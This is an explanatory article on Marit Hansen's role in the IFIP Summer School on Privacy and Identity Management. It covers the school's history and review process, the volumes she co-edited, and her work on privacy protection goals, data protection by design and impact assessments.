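# Marit Hansen and the IFIP Summer School on Privacy and Identity Management

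## What is the IFIP summer school, and which of its volumes did Marit Hansen edit?

The IFIP Summer School on Privacy and Identity Management is a yearly meeting of four to six days where doctoral and master's students present research on personal data and digital identity to senior researchers, lawyers and practitioners. Its parent body, the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), is an umbrella organisation of national computing societies. "Identity management" covers how people and systems create, prove, use and limit digital identities. Springer publishes selected papers from the school as a book. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist who became head of the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein in 2015, co-edited six of these books, from schools held between 2009 and 2017.

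### Hansen's career and office

Hansen took a diploma in computer science in 1995 and has worked on privacy and security ever since. According to CPDP's *Marit Hansen*, a speaker's biography from the conference Computers, Privacy and Data Protection, she spent seven years as deputy commissioner before she took over the state's data protection authority, the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD). She was therefore already deputy commissioner when she helped to organise the 2009 summer school. In *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert*, the state's minister-president, Albig (2015), called her predecessor Germany's best-known data protection advocate. He gave the speech in Kiel on 3 September 2015, at a ceremony that marked Weichert's departure and Hansen's start.

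Hansen specialises in data protection by design, which means building data protection into a system from the start, and data protection by default, which means making a system's standard settings the protective ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union law applicable since May 2018, requires both, and she works on their technical and legal sides. She belongs to a working group on data protection engineering at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Another speaker biography, *Ms. Marit Hansen*, also lists a seat on the German government's Data Ethics Commission and an honorary doctorate from Karlstad University in Sweden for her contribution to education and research on privacy-enhancing technologies. Karlstad has hosted the summer school three times, and Simone Fischer-Hübner, a professor at the university, is its most regular organiser.

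Hansen's time as commissioner appears to be ending. ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), its annual report for 2025, still lists her on the title page as state commissioner for data protection and for access to information, and as head of the ULD. But on 30 September 2026, ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026), a regional news item, reported that someone named Ambrock was soon to succeed her as state commissioner. It is unclear whether the handover had taken place by early December 2026.

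### IFIP's working groups

IFIP does its work through technical committees, each of which has a set of numbered working groups. The figure before the point is the committee's number: committee 9 deals with computing and society, committee 11 with security and privacy. Four groups stood behind the schools of Hansen's first years as an organiser:

- 9.2, on social accountability and computing
- 9.6/11.7, a joint group of the two committees, on IT misuse and the law
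- 11.4, on network security
- 11.6, on identity management

Because the school answers to a group on social accountability, a group on law and two technical groups, it has to cover all of their subjects. The organisers have asked year after year for papers that combine technical, legal, social, ethical and psychological perspectives.

The school's sponsors have varied, as the subtitles of its books show. Groups 9.2, 9.6/11.7 and 11.6 ran the 2007 school, and 11.4 had joined them by 2009. Group 9.5, also from committee 9, appears in the subtitle of Hansen, Hoepman and colleagues' *Privacy and Identity Management for Emerging Services and Technologies* (2014), the book of the 2013 school. Special interest group 9.2.2 was added a year later, in Camenisch, Fischer-Hübner and Hansen's *Privacy and Identity Management for the Future Internet* (2015). This list, the longest the school has had, was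 unchanged in Aspinall, Camenisch and colleagues' *Privacy and Identity Management. Time for a Revolution?* (2016). Group 11.4 is missing from Hansen, Kosta and colleagues' *Privacy and Identity Management. The Smart Revolution* (2018), and 9.5 from the book of the 2021 school. For the 2025 school, the publisher's description of *Privacy and Identity Management* mentions only 9.6/11.7 and 11.6.

IFIP WG 11.6 has the strongest stake in the school, which it calls its main activity on its *Events* page. The group also used to run a research conference on identity management, IDMAN, which met in Rotterdam in 2007, Oslo in 2010 and London in 2013. It then concentrated on the summer school because researchers were under growing pressure to present only at highly ranked conferences and another IDMAN looked hard to arrange. The school also brings in new members, because the rules in the *WG 11.6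 Factsheet* allow scientists and practitioners who have attended or contributed to one of the group's events to apply to join.

### From Karlstad to Leuven

It is unclear when or where the series began, as the list kept by IFIP WG 11.6 gives no place or date for the "1st IFIP Summer School". The second was held in Karlstad in 2003, and the third was held there four years later.

The IFIP groups ran the third school, on 6–10 August 2007, jointly with FIDIS, an EU-funded network of research groups on identity in the information society. FIDIS wanted to bring together doctoral students from its members' different disciplines. It counted the event as the "first annual FIDIS Summer School", so the same school has two numbers. FIDIS reported that more than 55 delegates from 20 countries took part. It hoped to create links between its partners that would outlast its own funding, and IFIP was a good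 choice of partner for that purpose, since the school has continued for almost two decades.

The 2008 school was held in Brno in the Czech Republic. PrimeLife, an EU project on protecting privacy over a whole lifetime, was the partner for the next three schools, at Nice in 2009, Helsingborg in 2010 and Trento in 2011. The Nice programme, which IFIP has kept online, gives an idea of how such a week ran. Keynote lectures were held in the mornings and parallel workshops on most afternoons. Each workshop speaker had 30 minutes to present a paper and 15 minutes for discussion. The thirteen keynote speakers came from universities, from companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Symantec, and from the French data protection authority, CNIL. Microsoft Research funded grants for students from Central and Eastern Europe.

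The list has no school for 2012. When the series resumed at Radboud University in Nijmegen in June 2013, no single EU project co-organised it any more. IFIP's *Preliminary Call for Papers* instead named A4Cloud, ABC4Trust, PRISMS and DigiDeas as cooperating partners. Two of them took part again at Patras in Greece in 2014, where A4Cloud gave a tutorial and ABC4Trust a series of workshops. Research projects had thus moved from running the school to supplying part of its programme, while the working groups and a small circle of organisers provided continuity.

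From 2013 the school has met every year:

- Edinburgh (2015), Karlstad (2016) and Ispra in Italy (2017), the site of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre
- Vienna (2018), on IFIP's theme of fairness, accountability and transparency in the age of big data, and Brugg/Windisch in Switzerland (2019)
- three online schools with nominal hosts in Maribor (2020), Esch-sur-Alzette (2021) and Brunswick (2022); the 2021 call from IFIP described the relationship between cybersecurity and privacy as "complicated"
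- Oslo (2023), Madrid (2024), Copenhagen (2025) and Leuven (2026)

The school has remained small. IFIP WG 11.6 puts usual attendance at 50 to 90 people, so the 2007 school, with 55 delegates, was near the bottom of the range. The twentieth school was held at the Technical University of Denmark on 19–22 August 2025. The programme in IFIP's *Privacy and Data Protection in a Rapidly Changing World* lists six keynotes, six main paper sessions and four workshops. Early registration cost 4,400 Danish kroner, about €590.

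The 2026 school is set for 10–14 August at KU Leuven in Belgium. In its call, IFIP asked whether regulation and innovation are "catalysts or antagonists", and gave identity verification and AI-assisted services as examples of innovation. The Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences (H-BRS) recommended the school in February in its *Call for Participation* (2026), and mentioned that one of its professors, Stefan Schiffner, had studied at Leuven. Schiffner also sits on the school's steering committee.

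### The six volumes

All the books in the table below belong to Springer's series IFIP Advances in Information and Communication Technology (AICT). They are post-proceedings, meaning that authors revised their papers after the school and reviewers then read them again. IFIP's digital library lists the editors of the two earliest books, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the series numbers of both books.

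| School | Title | Hansen's co-editors | AICT number and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, 2009 | *Privacy and Identity Management for Life* | Michele Bezzi, Penny Duquenoy, Simone Fischer-Hübner, Ge Zhang | 320 (2010) |
| Helsingborg, 2010 | *Privacy and Identity Management for Life* | Simone Fischer-Hübner, Penny Duquenoy, Ronald Leenes, Ge Zhang | 352 (2011) |
| Nijmegen, 2013 | *Privacy and Identity Management for Emerging Services and Technologies* | Jaap-Henk Hoepman, Ronald Leenes, Diane Whitehouse | 421 (2014) |
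| Patras, 2014 | *Privacy and Identity Management for the Future Internet in the Age of Globalisation* | Jan Camenisch, Simone Fischer-Hübner | 457 (2015) |
| Edinburgh, 2015 | *Privacy and Identity Management. Time for a Revolution?* | David Aspinall, Jan Camenisch, Simone Fischer-Hübner, Charles D. Raab | 476 (2016) |
| Ispra, 2017 | *Privacy and Identity Management. The Smart Revolution* | Eleni Kosta, Igor Nai-Fovino, Simone Fischer-Hübner | 526 (2018) |

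Fischer-Hübner co-edited five of the six volumes, all but Nijmegen, which makes her Hansen's most frequent co-editor by far. The books also grew, from 249 pages for the Nijmegen volume to 371 for the Ispra volume.

All three PrimeLife schools produced a book called *Privacy and Identity Management for Life*, but Hansen edited only two of them. Camenisch, Bruno Crispo, Fischer-Hübner, Leenes and Giovanni Russello edited the third, from Trento. Because the books share a title, the place or series number is needed to tell which ones Hansen edited.

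She did not edit the volume from the 2016 Karlstad school either, and the Ispra volume was the last she edited. Michael Friedewald, Stephan Krenn, Ina Schiering and Stefan Schiffner edited *Privacy and Identity Management: Between Data Protection and Security* (AICT 644), which came from the 2021 online school. The 2023 Oslo school led to *Sharing in a Digital World*, whose publication the organisers announced on the school's home page, IFIP's *Meeting points for social events*, in time for the Madrid school. The Copenhagen volume took its school's theme, *Privacy and Data Protection in a Rapidly Changing World*. Because others edited these later books, a chapter on machine learning in any of them is not evidence of Hansen's editorial choices.

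### Her posts in the organisation

Hansen's name first appears among the organisers at Nice in 2009, where she was co-chair of the programme committee with Duquenoy and Fischer-Hübner. Duquenoy was at that time chair of working group 9.2 and Fischer-Hübner vice chair of 11.6. The list published by IFIP gives no IFIP office for Hansen, only her post at the ULD, so a member of a supervisory authority was selecting papers alongside two academics from the working groups. She also chaired a keynote session on lifelong privacy and the closing panel on the direction of privacy research. (The Markus Hansen who spoke at Nice about privacy in cloud computing is a different person, and references to "M. Hansen" from these years need checking.)

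Hansen was programme co-chair again at Nijmegen in 2013, with Hoepman and Whitehouse, while Leenes was general chair. At Patras in 2014 she was general chair, and Camenisch, Fischer-Hübner and Leenes ran the programme. She chaired the opening day's three keynotes and the final panel. IFIP's programme also lists her as a keynote speaker, on data protection after Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance.

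Hansen's posts at Helsingborg in 2010, Edinburgh in 2015 and Ispra in 2017 are harder to establish, but she probably held a chair at each, since she edited all three volumes and the editors at three other schools were nearly all chairs. The four editors of the Nijmegen volume were the general chair and the three programme chairs. All three Patras editors were chairs, as were four of the five Nice editors, the exception being Ge Zhang.

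At Copenhagen in 2025, Hansen sat on the twelve-member steering committee under Fischer-Hübner. She was no longer a chair or a member of the programme committee, which reads and selects the papers. Six of the steering committee's members, including Hansen, had served on or chaired the programme committee at Nice in 2009. The ULD still took part in selecting papers through her colleague Felix Bieker, who belonged to both committees.

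## How does the school turn a student's draft into a published chapter, and who came back?

Bieker and the rest of the programme committee do most of their reading after the school ends. By the time they give a student's paper a full review, the other participants have already discussed it.

### From abstract to chapter

Under IFIP's *Paper Submission and Review Process* for the 2026 school, a student first submits an extended abstract of two to four pages. The programme chairs check that it fits the call and choose the papers for presentation. The student then writes a full draft of up to 16 pages, which the organisers share with the other participants so that they can prepare. IFIP calls the collected drafts "(unreviewed) pre-proceedings" because no reviewer has assessed them yet.

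At the school, the student presents the paper and the audience discusses it. The student can then submit a revised version of up to 18 pages; the two extra pages leave room for changes. The programme committee reviews this version and accepts, conditionally accepts or rejects it. A conditionally accepted paper goes into the Springer book only after a satisfactory revision.

In 2025, IFIP allowed one week for deciding on abstracts and asked for full drafts two weeks before the school. Authors then had just under six weeks, until 30 September, to revise their papers. They could expect reviews by mid-November and had to deliver the final text by mid-December. At least one author of each accepted abstract had to attend the school.

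When Hansen was general chair in 2014, IFIP called the procedure a "two-phase review". The programme committee selected papers from extended abstracts, and participants received only short versions before the school. Authors wrote the full paper of 8 to 16 pages afterwards, and the committee then reviewed it. The main difference today is that participants discuss a complete draft, so they can comment on the argument and evidence as well as the idea. The first selection is also lighter.

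IFIP now calls its process a "three-phase review". In the preface to the 2021 book, *Privacy and Identity Management*, the editors list the phases as the selection of abstracts, the review of full papers, and a period for revision and resubmission. This is less of a change than it sounds, because authors from the 2009 school also had time to revise. IFIP promised them comments by mid-January 2010 and wanted final papers by 10 February.

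A new rule in 2026 requires authors to show what they have changed since the pre-proceedings version, for example with a cover letter, colour-coding or a "diff" (a comparison that marks every altered passage). IFIP had told authors to address the feedback since at least 2009, but reviewers had to compare the two versions themselves to check whether they had done so.

This process is a lot of work for a volume's editors. Most of them are also chairs, so they help to choose the abstracts and later judge whether authors have met the conditions for acceptance. For the 2021 book, they got two to three reviews of each full paper from a programme committee of 35 people, including Hansen. They also offered "in-depth shepherding", or close guidance during revision, to authors who needed it. The book's nine student papers included one on taxpayers' rights and another on a blockchain-based system for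 monitoring patients remotely, and few reviewers could have judged both.

### What the selection figures count

The table covers seven schools. Hansen co-edited the books from Edinburgh and Ispra. The Karlstad book is Lehmann, Whitehouse and colleagues' *Privacy and Identity Management. Facing up to Next Steps* (2017). The figures for 2019 come from Friedewald, Önen and colleagues' *Preface. Privacy and identity management. Data for better living* (2020). The two most recent books are *Privacy and Identity Management. Generating Futures* (2025), from Madrid, and the Copenhagen volume edited by Drechsler, Martin and colleagues (2026).

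| School | Submissions | Papers chosen | Other contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, 2015 | 43 | 14 full | 4 keynote papers | Aspinall and colleagues |
| Karlstad, 2016 | 42 | 17 full, 1 short | None: the 18 papers are the whole book | Lehmann and colleagues |
| Ispra, 2017 | 48 | 12 full | 5 invited and 4 workshop papers | Hansen and colleagues |
| Brugg/Windisch, 2019 | 31 abstracts | 22 | Workshop, tutorial and invited papers | Friedewald and colleagues |
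| Online, 2021 | 23 abstracts | 9 | 2 keynote papers, 3 workshop and tutorial papers | *Privacy and Identity Management* |
| Madrid, 2024 | 11 | 9 full | 1 keynote paper | *Generating Futures* |
| Copenhagen, 2025 | 27 | 18 full | Unclear | Drechsler and colleagues |

Dividing chosen papers by submissions gives an acceptance rate of 33% for Edinburgh and 67% for Copenhagen. These rates don't show that the school has become half as selective, because what counts as a submission or a chosen paper changes from year to year.

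A "submission" can mean a short abstract or a finished paper. The 2021 editors give the clearest figures. They received 23 abstracts, 20 authors presented, and nine papers reached the book, so most of the drop came after the presentations. The editors do not report how many of the other eleven presenters submitted a full paper, so the reviewers may have rejected many papers or hardly any. Madrid's 11 submissions were probably full papers, since 11 is very few for a four-day school. That would explain the high acceptance rate of 82%.

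The number of chosen papers is just as uneven. The Karlstad book has 18 chapters, including keynote and workshop papers, so fewer than 18 came through the ordinary student route. For Ispra, the publisher says all 21 papers, including invited ones, were selected from 48 submissions. That is 44% of submissions, or 25% counting only the full papers. In Copenhagen, authors presented 21 papers in the main sessions. *Privacy and Identity Management. Privacy and Data Protection in a Rapidly Changing World* opens with a chapter on police use of facial recognition, which was also a keynote topic, so its 18 papers may not all be by students either.

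Attendance is easier to compare. Gasson, Kumpost and Matyas (2008), in *FIDIS International Summer School*, listed 52 participants from 14 countries at Brno. About 90 people came to Karlstad in 2016, the top of the working group's usual range of 50 to 90. Of these, 35 were doctoral students presenting their research. Karlstad University, in *IFIP Summer School Attracts Impressive Field of Student Researchers* (2016), attributed the demand to the new EU data protection rules and to big data. (The university also dated the first IFIP summer school to 1991, but the working group's own list doesn't include that date.) More than 60 people attended in 2019, and more than 40 attended online in 2021.

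### Credits and prizes

A student whose paper fails the final review can still earn credits under ECTS, the European system for recognising study across universities. Students have been able to earn them since at least 2008, although IFIP stressed in its 2018 call that the school was not a "taught course". In 2025, a student could earn 1.5 credits by attending and writing a short essay on how the sessions related to their research. Three credits required an abstract, a presentation and evidence that the student had dealt with the feedback, either in a longer version or in a rebuttal. The 2026 rule on publication requires all authors to show that they have dealt with feedback, as students seeking full credit already had to.

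Karlstad University has been central to this arrangement. Fischer-Hübner signed the certificates for the 2009 school, and the university offers the school as a doctoral course, *Interdisciplinary IFIP Summer School on Privacy and Identity Management*, in computer science, information systems, law and psychology.

The organisers also award prizes, for which the 2014 rules counted both the paper and the talk. A senior researcher could be a co-author, provided that the main work was clearly the student's. The winners show the range of subjects:

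- Aleksandra Kuczerawy of KU Leuven won in 2009 for a paper on whether EU data protection law applied to Facebook.
- Michael Dowd's winning paper of 2010, named in Karlstad University's *IFIP summerschool*, dealt with young adults' attitudes to online privacy.
- Claudia Quelle of Tilburg University won in 2016 with a paper on the responsibility of data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to process personal data.
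- Nicola Leschke and Maria Skwarcan shared the honours for best presentation in 2025. Leschke spoke about the engineering of access to personal data, and Skwarcan about services that make users pay or consent to data use.

### Who came back

IFIP has long wanted young researchers to leave the school with colleagues as well as a publication. Some returned in more senior roles, and Felix Bieker has one of the longest records. He presented a paper on the EU's highest court and data retention in 2014 and wrote a chapter on data protection impact assessments with Hansen and two others for the Ispra volume. He contributed a workshop paper on surveillance in 2021 and had joined the steering committee by 2025. However, Bieker works at Hansen's authority, which could explain much of his involvement.

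Silvia De Conca also had a tie to an organiser. She wrote a chapter on home assistant robots for the Ispra volume as a doctoral researcher at Tilburg University's institute for law, technology and society, where Eleni Kosta, one of the volume's editors, also worked. (IFIP's digital library lists De Conca as "Silvia Conca".) By 2025 she was at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and on the steering committee. In between, Bieker, De Conca and colleagues (2025) edited the Madrid volume, and all four of its editors had been authors at Ispra.

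Kosta, by contrast, returned as an established colleague rather than a newcomer the school had trained. She was a keynote speaker and programme committee member in 2009, and became co-editor of the Ispra volume in 2017.

Ge Zhang attended the school in 2008, presented in 2009 and then co-edited that year's book with Hansen. Sebastian Pape presented a survey of anonymous credentials in 2008 and returned as a keynote speaker 13 years later. Agnieszka Kitkowska, who had written a paper for the Ispra school, gave a keynote in Copenhagen.

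Individual careers like these are easy to pick out after the fact, so a count is a useful check. Of the 25 people on the Copenhagen school's committees, 14 appear as authors in the Ispra volume, according to the contents list of Hansen and colleagues. Eight of the 14 had been on the Nice committee in 2009 or had given keynotes in 2014. The other six are Bieker, De Conca, Stephan Krenn, Yod Samuel Martín, Ina Schiering and Yefim Shulman. This is good evidence of a working community that has taken in new members.

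The community is small, though. About 70 people wrote for the Ispra volume, and about four in five of them had no committee post in Copenhagen. Only three of the 52 Brno participants, Fischer-Hübner, Kai Rannenberg and Diane Whitehouse, were on a committee in 2025, and all three had already been on the programme committee in 2008. Hansen was also on the 2008 committee, a year before she first co-chaired one, but she is not on the list of participants.

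These long-serving members give the school continuity. Fischer-Hübner co-chaired the programme in 2008 and chaired the steering committee in 2025. Rannenberg gave keynotes in Brno and Patras and led a workshop in Copenhagen. Charles Raab gave a keynote in 2009 and co-edited the 2015 and 2016 books. Whitehouse ran sessions on eHealth before she became an editor.

As a result, editors often publish in their own books. Hansen did so in the Ispra volume, and Schiering co-wrote one of the nine student papers in the 2021 book, which she co-edited. IFIP's published procedure has no rule on who should handle such papers.

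### European projects and institutions

European research projects supply much of the program around the student papers. ETICA joined PrimeLife at Helsingborg in 2010, and the Edinburgh volume includes results from A4Cloud, FutureID, PrismaCloud and PRISMS. Three EU pilot projects for a cybersecurity competence network, SPARTA, CyberSec4Europe and CONCORDIA, cooperated in 2021. Forum Privatheit, a German research project on privacy, has supported several schools.

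The projects get an audience and a publication in return. At Ispra, CREDENTIAL and PRISMACLOUD demonstrated prototypes for storing and sharing sensitive data on cloud servers that the user does not trust. Slamanig, Striecks, Zanini and colleagues then published the talks in *Secure and Privacy-Friendly Storage and Data Processing in the Cloud*, together with comments from students, senior researchers and data protection agencies. Students could thus see research under development, and the developers heard from regulators.

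Like the funding, the participants and committee members come mostly from Europe. Fifty of the 52 participants at Brno came from European institutions, and the other two worked in Canada and India. In 2025, 23 of the 25 committee members had European affiliations, and half of the steering committee worked in Germany. IFIP has tried to widen access, and its digital equity support helped students from Brazil and Costa Rica attend in 2016.

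### The standing of the proceedings

The pressure to publish only at highly ranked conferences, which halted the IDMAN series, also affects the school. A doctoral student with a strong result may prefer to send it elsewhere. Submissions appear to have fallen from over 40 a year in 2015 to 2017 to 31 in 2019 and 23 in 2021, although the pandemic probably reduced the last figure. This comparison assumes that the 2015 to 2017 figures counted abstracts, which seems likely. Publication is also slow. The organisers expected the Copenhagen book in spring 2026, but its publication date was 15 August, almost a year after the school.

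The school instead helps students with papers that are not yet ready for such a conference. In IFIP's *Factsheet WG 11.6 Identity Management* (2023), the working group says that younger doctoral students especially value the three rounds of review as a way to reach the required scientific standard. This is plausible, but it comes from the organisers rather than the students.

Gasson and colleagues likewise described the feedback from Brno as "overwhelmingly positive" and credited the review process with a high-quality book. They finished their report in October 2008, about six weeks after the school and before the authors had submitted their final papers for the second review, so participants could judge the discussions but not yet the book. Comparing citation counts for the school's chapters with those for similar papers from ranked conferences would be a better test of whether researchers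 outside the school use the chapters.

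## What subjects did Hansen's volumes take up, and what did she contribute herself?

The six volumes Hansen co-edited begin with personal data that build up over a lifetime and end with household devices that send data to their makers. Her own writing for the school deals with the narrower problem of how a system's designers, and the authority that inspects it, can judge whether it treats personal data properly. Three of her chapters on this appeared in volumes that others edited.

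### From lifelong privacy to smart devices

The 2009 and 2010 schools dealt with privacy throughout a person's life. In its call for the Nice school, IFIP warned that people struggle to remove outdated information about themselves from the Internet, which could leave their personal histories permanently exposed. The talks covered population registers, electronic passports, medical records and social networks. Kuczerawy's prize-winning paper on Facebook also fit the theme, because a company on another continent may hold a user's history, leaving it unclear whose law applies.

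A year later in Helsingborg, the programme of PrimeLife/IFIP (2010) included a panel, chaired by Hansen, on what "lifelong privacy" means. The resulting volume has a chapter by Thomas Keenan on privacy and security policies that backfire, and one by Norberto Gomes de Andrade that separates data protection, privacy and identity as legal concepts.

The 2013 Nijmegen volume, from Hansen and colleagues, moved on to emerging services and technologies. One group of its 19 papers deals with challenges to privacy, security and identity. A4Cloud, one of the cooperating projects, worked on accountability in cloud computing, where a customer often cannot tell which company is responsible for stored data.

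The call for the 2014 school in Patras dealt mainly with state surveillance, after Snowden had disclosed the practices of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. IFIP pointed out that the NSA's main task is to intercept the communications of people who are not US citizens, so one country's surveillance affects people everywhere. The cryptographer Bart Preneel gave a keynote on cryptography after Snowden. Other speakers discussed automated border control and drones at the EU's external borders, and Bieker's paper covered data retention laws, which require telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications.

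The Edinburgh school met in August 2015, eight months before the EU adopted the GDPR, so its speakers were discussing a draft. The publisher's description of the Edinburgh volume, *Privacy and Identity Management*, lists the new regulation alongside the American view of privacy, the measurement of privacy risks and privacy engineering.

Hansen co-chaired the programme committee for the 2017 Ispra school with Kosta and Igor Nai-Fovino. Its theme was "smart" devices. In the volume she edited with colleagues, Alexandr Railean and Delphine Reinhardt applied the idea of lifelong privacy to the life of a device. They surveyed people about how they buy, use and discard connected products, received 110 completed responses, and drew up nine recommendations for vendors. Sophia Kununka and two co-authors compared the privacy policies of Android and iOS apps with the data the apps sent to third parties,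 and found a substantial number of mismatches.

The preface to the Ispra volume also gives better selection figures than the publisher's count of 48 submissions. The school received 29 short papers, of which 14 were not expanded into full papers. The committee accepted 12 of the 15 full papers and turned down three.

### Proving one's age without giving a name

In 2014 the ABC4Trust project gave four workshops at Patras on attribute-based credentials. Such a credential is a signed set of statements about a person, from which the holder can prove one statement and keep the rest to herself. Suppose a website may admit only adults:

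1. A public office checks the holder's identity once and signs a credential that contains her name, address and date of birth. She keeps it on a card or phone.
2. The website asks for proof that she is at least 18. On 5 December 2026, this means a date of birth no later than 5 December 2008.
3. Her software computes a token from the credential. The token is a cryptographic proof that the office signed her credential and that the date of birth in it is early enough. It contains neither the date nor her name.
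4. The website checks the token with the office's public key. It learns that the office vouches for an adult. The office takes no part in this step, so it does not learn which site she visited.

An ordinary digital certificate cannot do this, because the signature covers the whole document and no longer matches if the holder blanks out a line. Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012) noted in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems* that some national identity cards, including Estonia's, therefore always sent the complete certificate. They named IBM's Identity Mixer and Microsoft's U-Prove as technologies that could reveal selected attributes instead.

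One of the Patras workshops dealt with how to identify an anonymous user who commits fraud and how to revoke the credential of a user who loses her card. "Inspection" allows a designated party to identify the user under conditions set in advance. When the office revokes a credential, it must not give websites a way to connect the user's past visits. Zwingelberg and Hansen also advised against public lists of revoked credentials, because only authorised parties, such as a website that has to check a card, should learn that a credential is no longer valid.

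The protection covers only what the credential itself would have revealed. A website can still recognise a returning visitor by a cookie or network address, and it can refuse to serve anyone who withholds their name.

### Hansen's talks, from Nice to Patras

Hansen's own contributions started with the lifelong theme, when she presented "Privacy from Womb to Tomb" at Nice with Maren Raguse, Katalin Storf and Harald Zwingelberg. The Dresden computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann chaired the workshop. At the start of life, parents have to make decisions about an infant's data, and towards the end, relatives or a guardian have to do so for someone who is no longer able to. All four presenters later wrote a 2011 chapter with five others on identity and privacy throughout life, for another book called *Privacy and Identity Management for Life*, from Camenisch, Fischer-Hübner and Kai Rannenberg.

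Hansen gave an invited talk at Trento in 2011, which Camenisch, Crispo and colleagues published the following year in *Privacy and Identity Management for Life*. *Top 10 Mistakes in System Design from a Privacy Perspective* (Hansen, 2012) drew on the daily work of a data protection authority. Some of the ten mistakes lie in the design of current systems, while others are habits of mind in the professions involved, including technology, law and economics. She described "linkage control", or control over who can join which pieces of data about a person, as an essence of privacy. A shop's record of a purchase may be harmless by itself but revealing once someone combines it with a medical file.

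Her 2014 keynote, "Privacy and Data Protection after the Summer of Snowden", came directly before Preneel's, so participants heard both a data protection official and a cryptographer speak about Snowden's disclosures in one morning.

### The six protection goals

The Trento talk also introduced the school to privacy protection goals, which run through Hansen's later work. Security specialists have assessed systems since the early 1980s by confidentiality, integrity and availability. These goals protect data from intruders and accidents, but an organisation can keep its data secure and still use them for the wrong purpose. Hansen and her colleagues therefore added unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. The definitions and techniques in the table follow *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015).

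| Goal | Requirement | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised parties cannot access the data or the services that process them | Encryption, access control |
| Integrity | Nobody can change data or services without authorisation or without detection | Digital signatures, two-person rules |
| Availability | Access is always possible, in a comprehensible form and in time | Backups, spare components |
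| Unlinkability | Nobody can link data across domains that have different purposes and contexts | Pseudonyms, separate databases |
| Transparency | People can understand and reconstruct all processing at any time, including its legal and organisational setting | Logs, documentation, breach notices |
| Intervenability | People can intervene in any current or planned processing | Stop buttons, manual override of automated decisions |

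Hansen was one of several people who developed the protection goals. Her ULD colleague Martin Rost published a German article on protection goals for data protection with Pfitzmann in 2009 and a white paper on them with Kirsten Bock in 2011. Bieker, Friedewald and colleagues (2016) cite both works, along with Hansen's own, in *A Process for Data Protection Impact Assessment*. Zwingelberg and Hansen traced the three new goals to a few researchers and the German data protection commissioners. By the time they wrote, some national or regional laws had adopted the terms.

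The scheme appealed mainly because engineers already knew the format. An international standard for security certification had included a "privacy class" since 1999, with entries such as anonymity and pseudonymity, but the class never gained the same standing as the three security goals. Zwingelberg and Hansen expected the scheme's goals to appeal to lawyers too, because lawyers weigh conflicting interests every day.

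### How the goals pull against each other

Hansen, Jensen and Rost arranged the goals in opposing pairs: confidentiality and availability, integrity and intervenability, and unlinkability and transparency. A backup, for example, makes data more available but adds a copy that someone could steal.

The conflict between unlinkability and transparency is clearest in the history function that Zwingelberg and Hansen examined for electronic identity cards. It would show the cardholder every organisation that had received her data, so that she knew where to complain, but it would also collect her dealings with doctors, banks and employers in a single file. Their solution was to limit who could see the links. The holder controls the file and can separate work from private life, delete entries or switch the function off. Her contacts cannot connect the different pseudonyms she has used with them.

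Honouring a person's right to erasure means altering an archive whose integrity depends on being complete. Identity cards raise a less obvious version of this conflict. Many people protect themselves by entering false details when a website asks for information it does not need, but they cannot do this with a card that transmits only verified data. Germany responded by requiring a certificate from any service that reads the card. A government authority issues the certificate only after checking that the service needs the data for its stated purpose.

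The scheme has no formula for ranking the goals. Zwingelberg and Hansen thought the right balance depended on the sensitivity of the data, the likely attackers and the law that applies. They also stressed that meeting the goals does not make the processing lawful. For example, a secret police file could score well on confidentiality and integrity and still have no legal basis.

### Data protection by design in the GDPR

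The GDPR made much of this advice mandatory. Hansen explained how in a chapter on data protection by design and by default in Lehmann and colleagues' Karlstad volume, two years before the regulation applied.

Under Article 25, a controller must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" when it decides how to process data and during the processing. It may take into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. Hansen expected controllers to use these factors at first mainly as reasons to do less. But they would have to justify leaving out a better measure, and an authority could check whether the justification was plausible. The authority can also impose fines of up to €10 million or, for companies, 2% of worldwide annual turnover. An earlier German rule on data minimisation had proved ineffective, in Hansen's view because no one could be fined for ignoring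 it.

The duty of data protection by default is stricter because it lacks the list of limiting conditions. A service's default settings must restrict processing to the data necessary for each purpose. Hansen reads this to mean that tracking based on personal data must be off until the user turns it on, which threatens services that people get in exchange for their data. She also foresaw that a company could get around the rule by making the protective setting barely usable and placing an unprotected version one click away.

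Her chapter identified a weakness that directly affects regulators. Article 25 binds the controller, such as a hospital that buys software, while the regulation merely encourages the software's manufacturer to consider data protection. Hansen hoped that public tenders would create demand for better products, and she thought the rules could become a "game changer" if everyone involved took them seriously. Six years later, Hansen (2022) gave a lecture in Gothenburg, *Practical problems in enforcing Data Protection by Design & by Default*, on the difficulties that authorities still faced.

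### The railway station workshop

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the analysis that the GDPR demands before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The regulation does not define "high risk" and offers little advice on method. At Ispra, Hansen, Bieker, Nicholas Martin and Michael Friedewald let participants try one out. Bieker, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, describe four phases:

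- **Preparation:** the controller assembles a team and describes the planned processing.
- **Execution:** the team identifies who or what could cause harm, evaluates the risks and selects safeguards. If the risk remains high, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before it starts.
- **Implementation:** the controller puts the safeguards in place, tests them and documents the results.
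- **Review:** the controller monitors the risks and repeats parts of the assessment when necessary.

Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Bieker and colleagues rejected this method for risks to fundamental rights and proposed grades such as "marginal", "limited", "serious" and "severe". Grades avoid putting a number on lost freedom of speech, though two assessors can easily disagree about whether a harm is serious or severe.

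One of the two practice cases was a police plan to install cameras in every railway station of an EU country. The system would identify travellers by comparing them with the national identity-card database and police files on suspects, "political extremists" and others. It would also look for suspicious behaviour, such as glancing around a lot or leaving luggage behind, and for danger, such as someone walking drunkenly near the platform edge. It would automatically alert the station's security staff, the city's anti-terror units or the station's health and safety staff, and store the data for up to a year.

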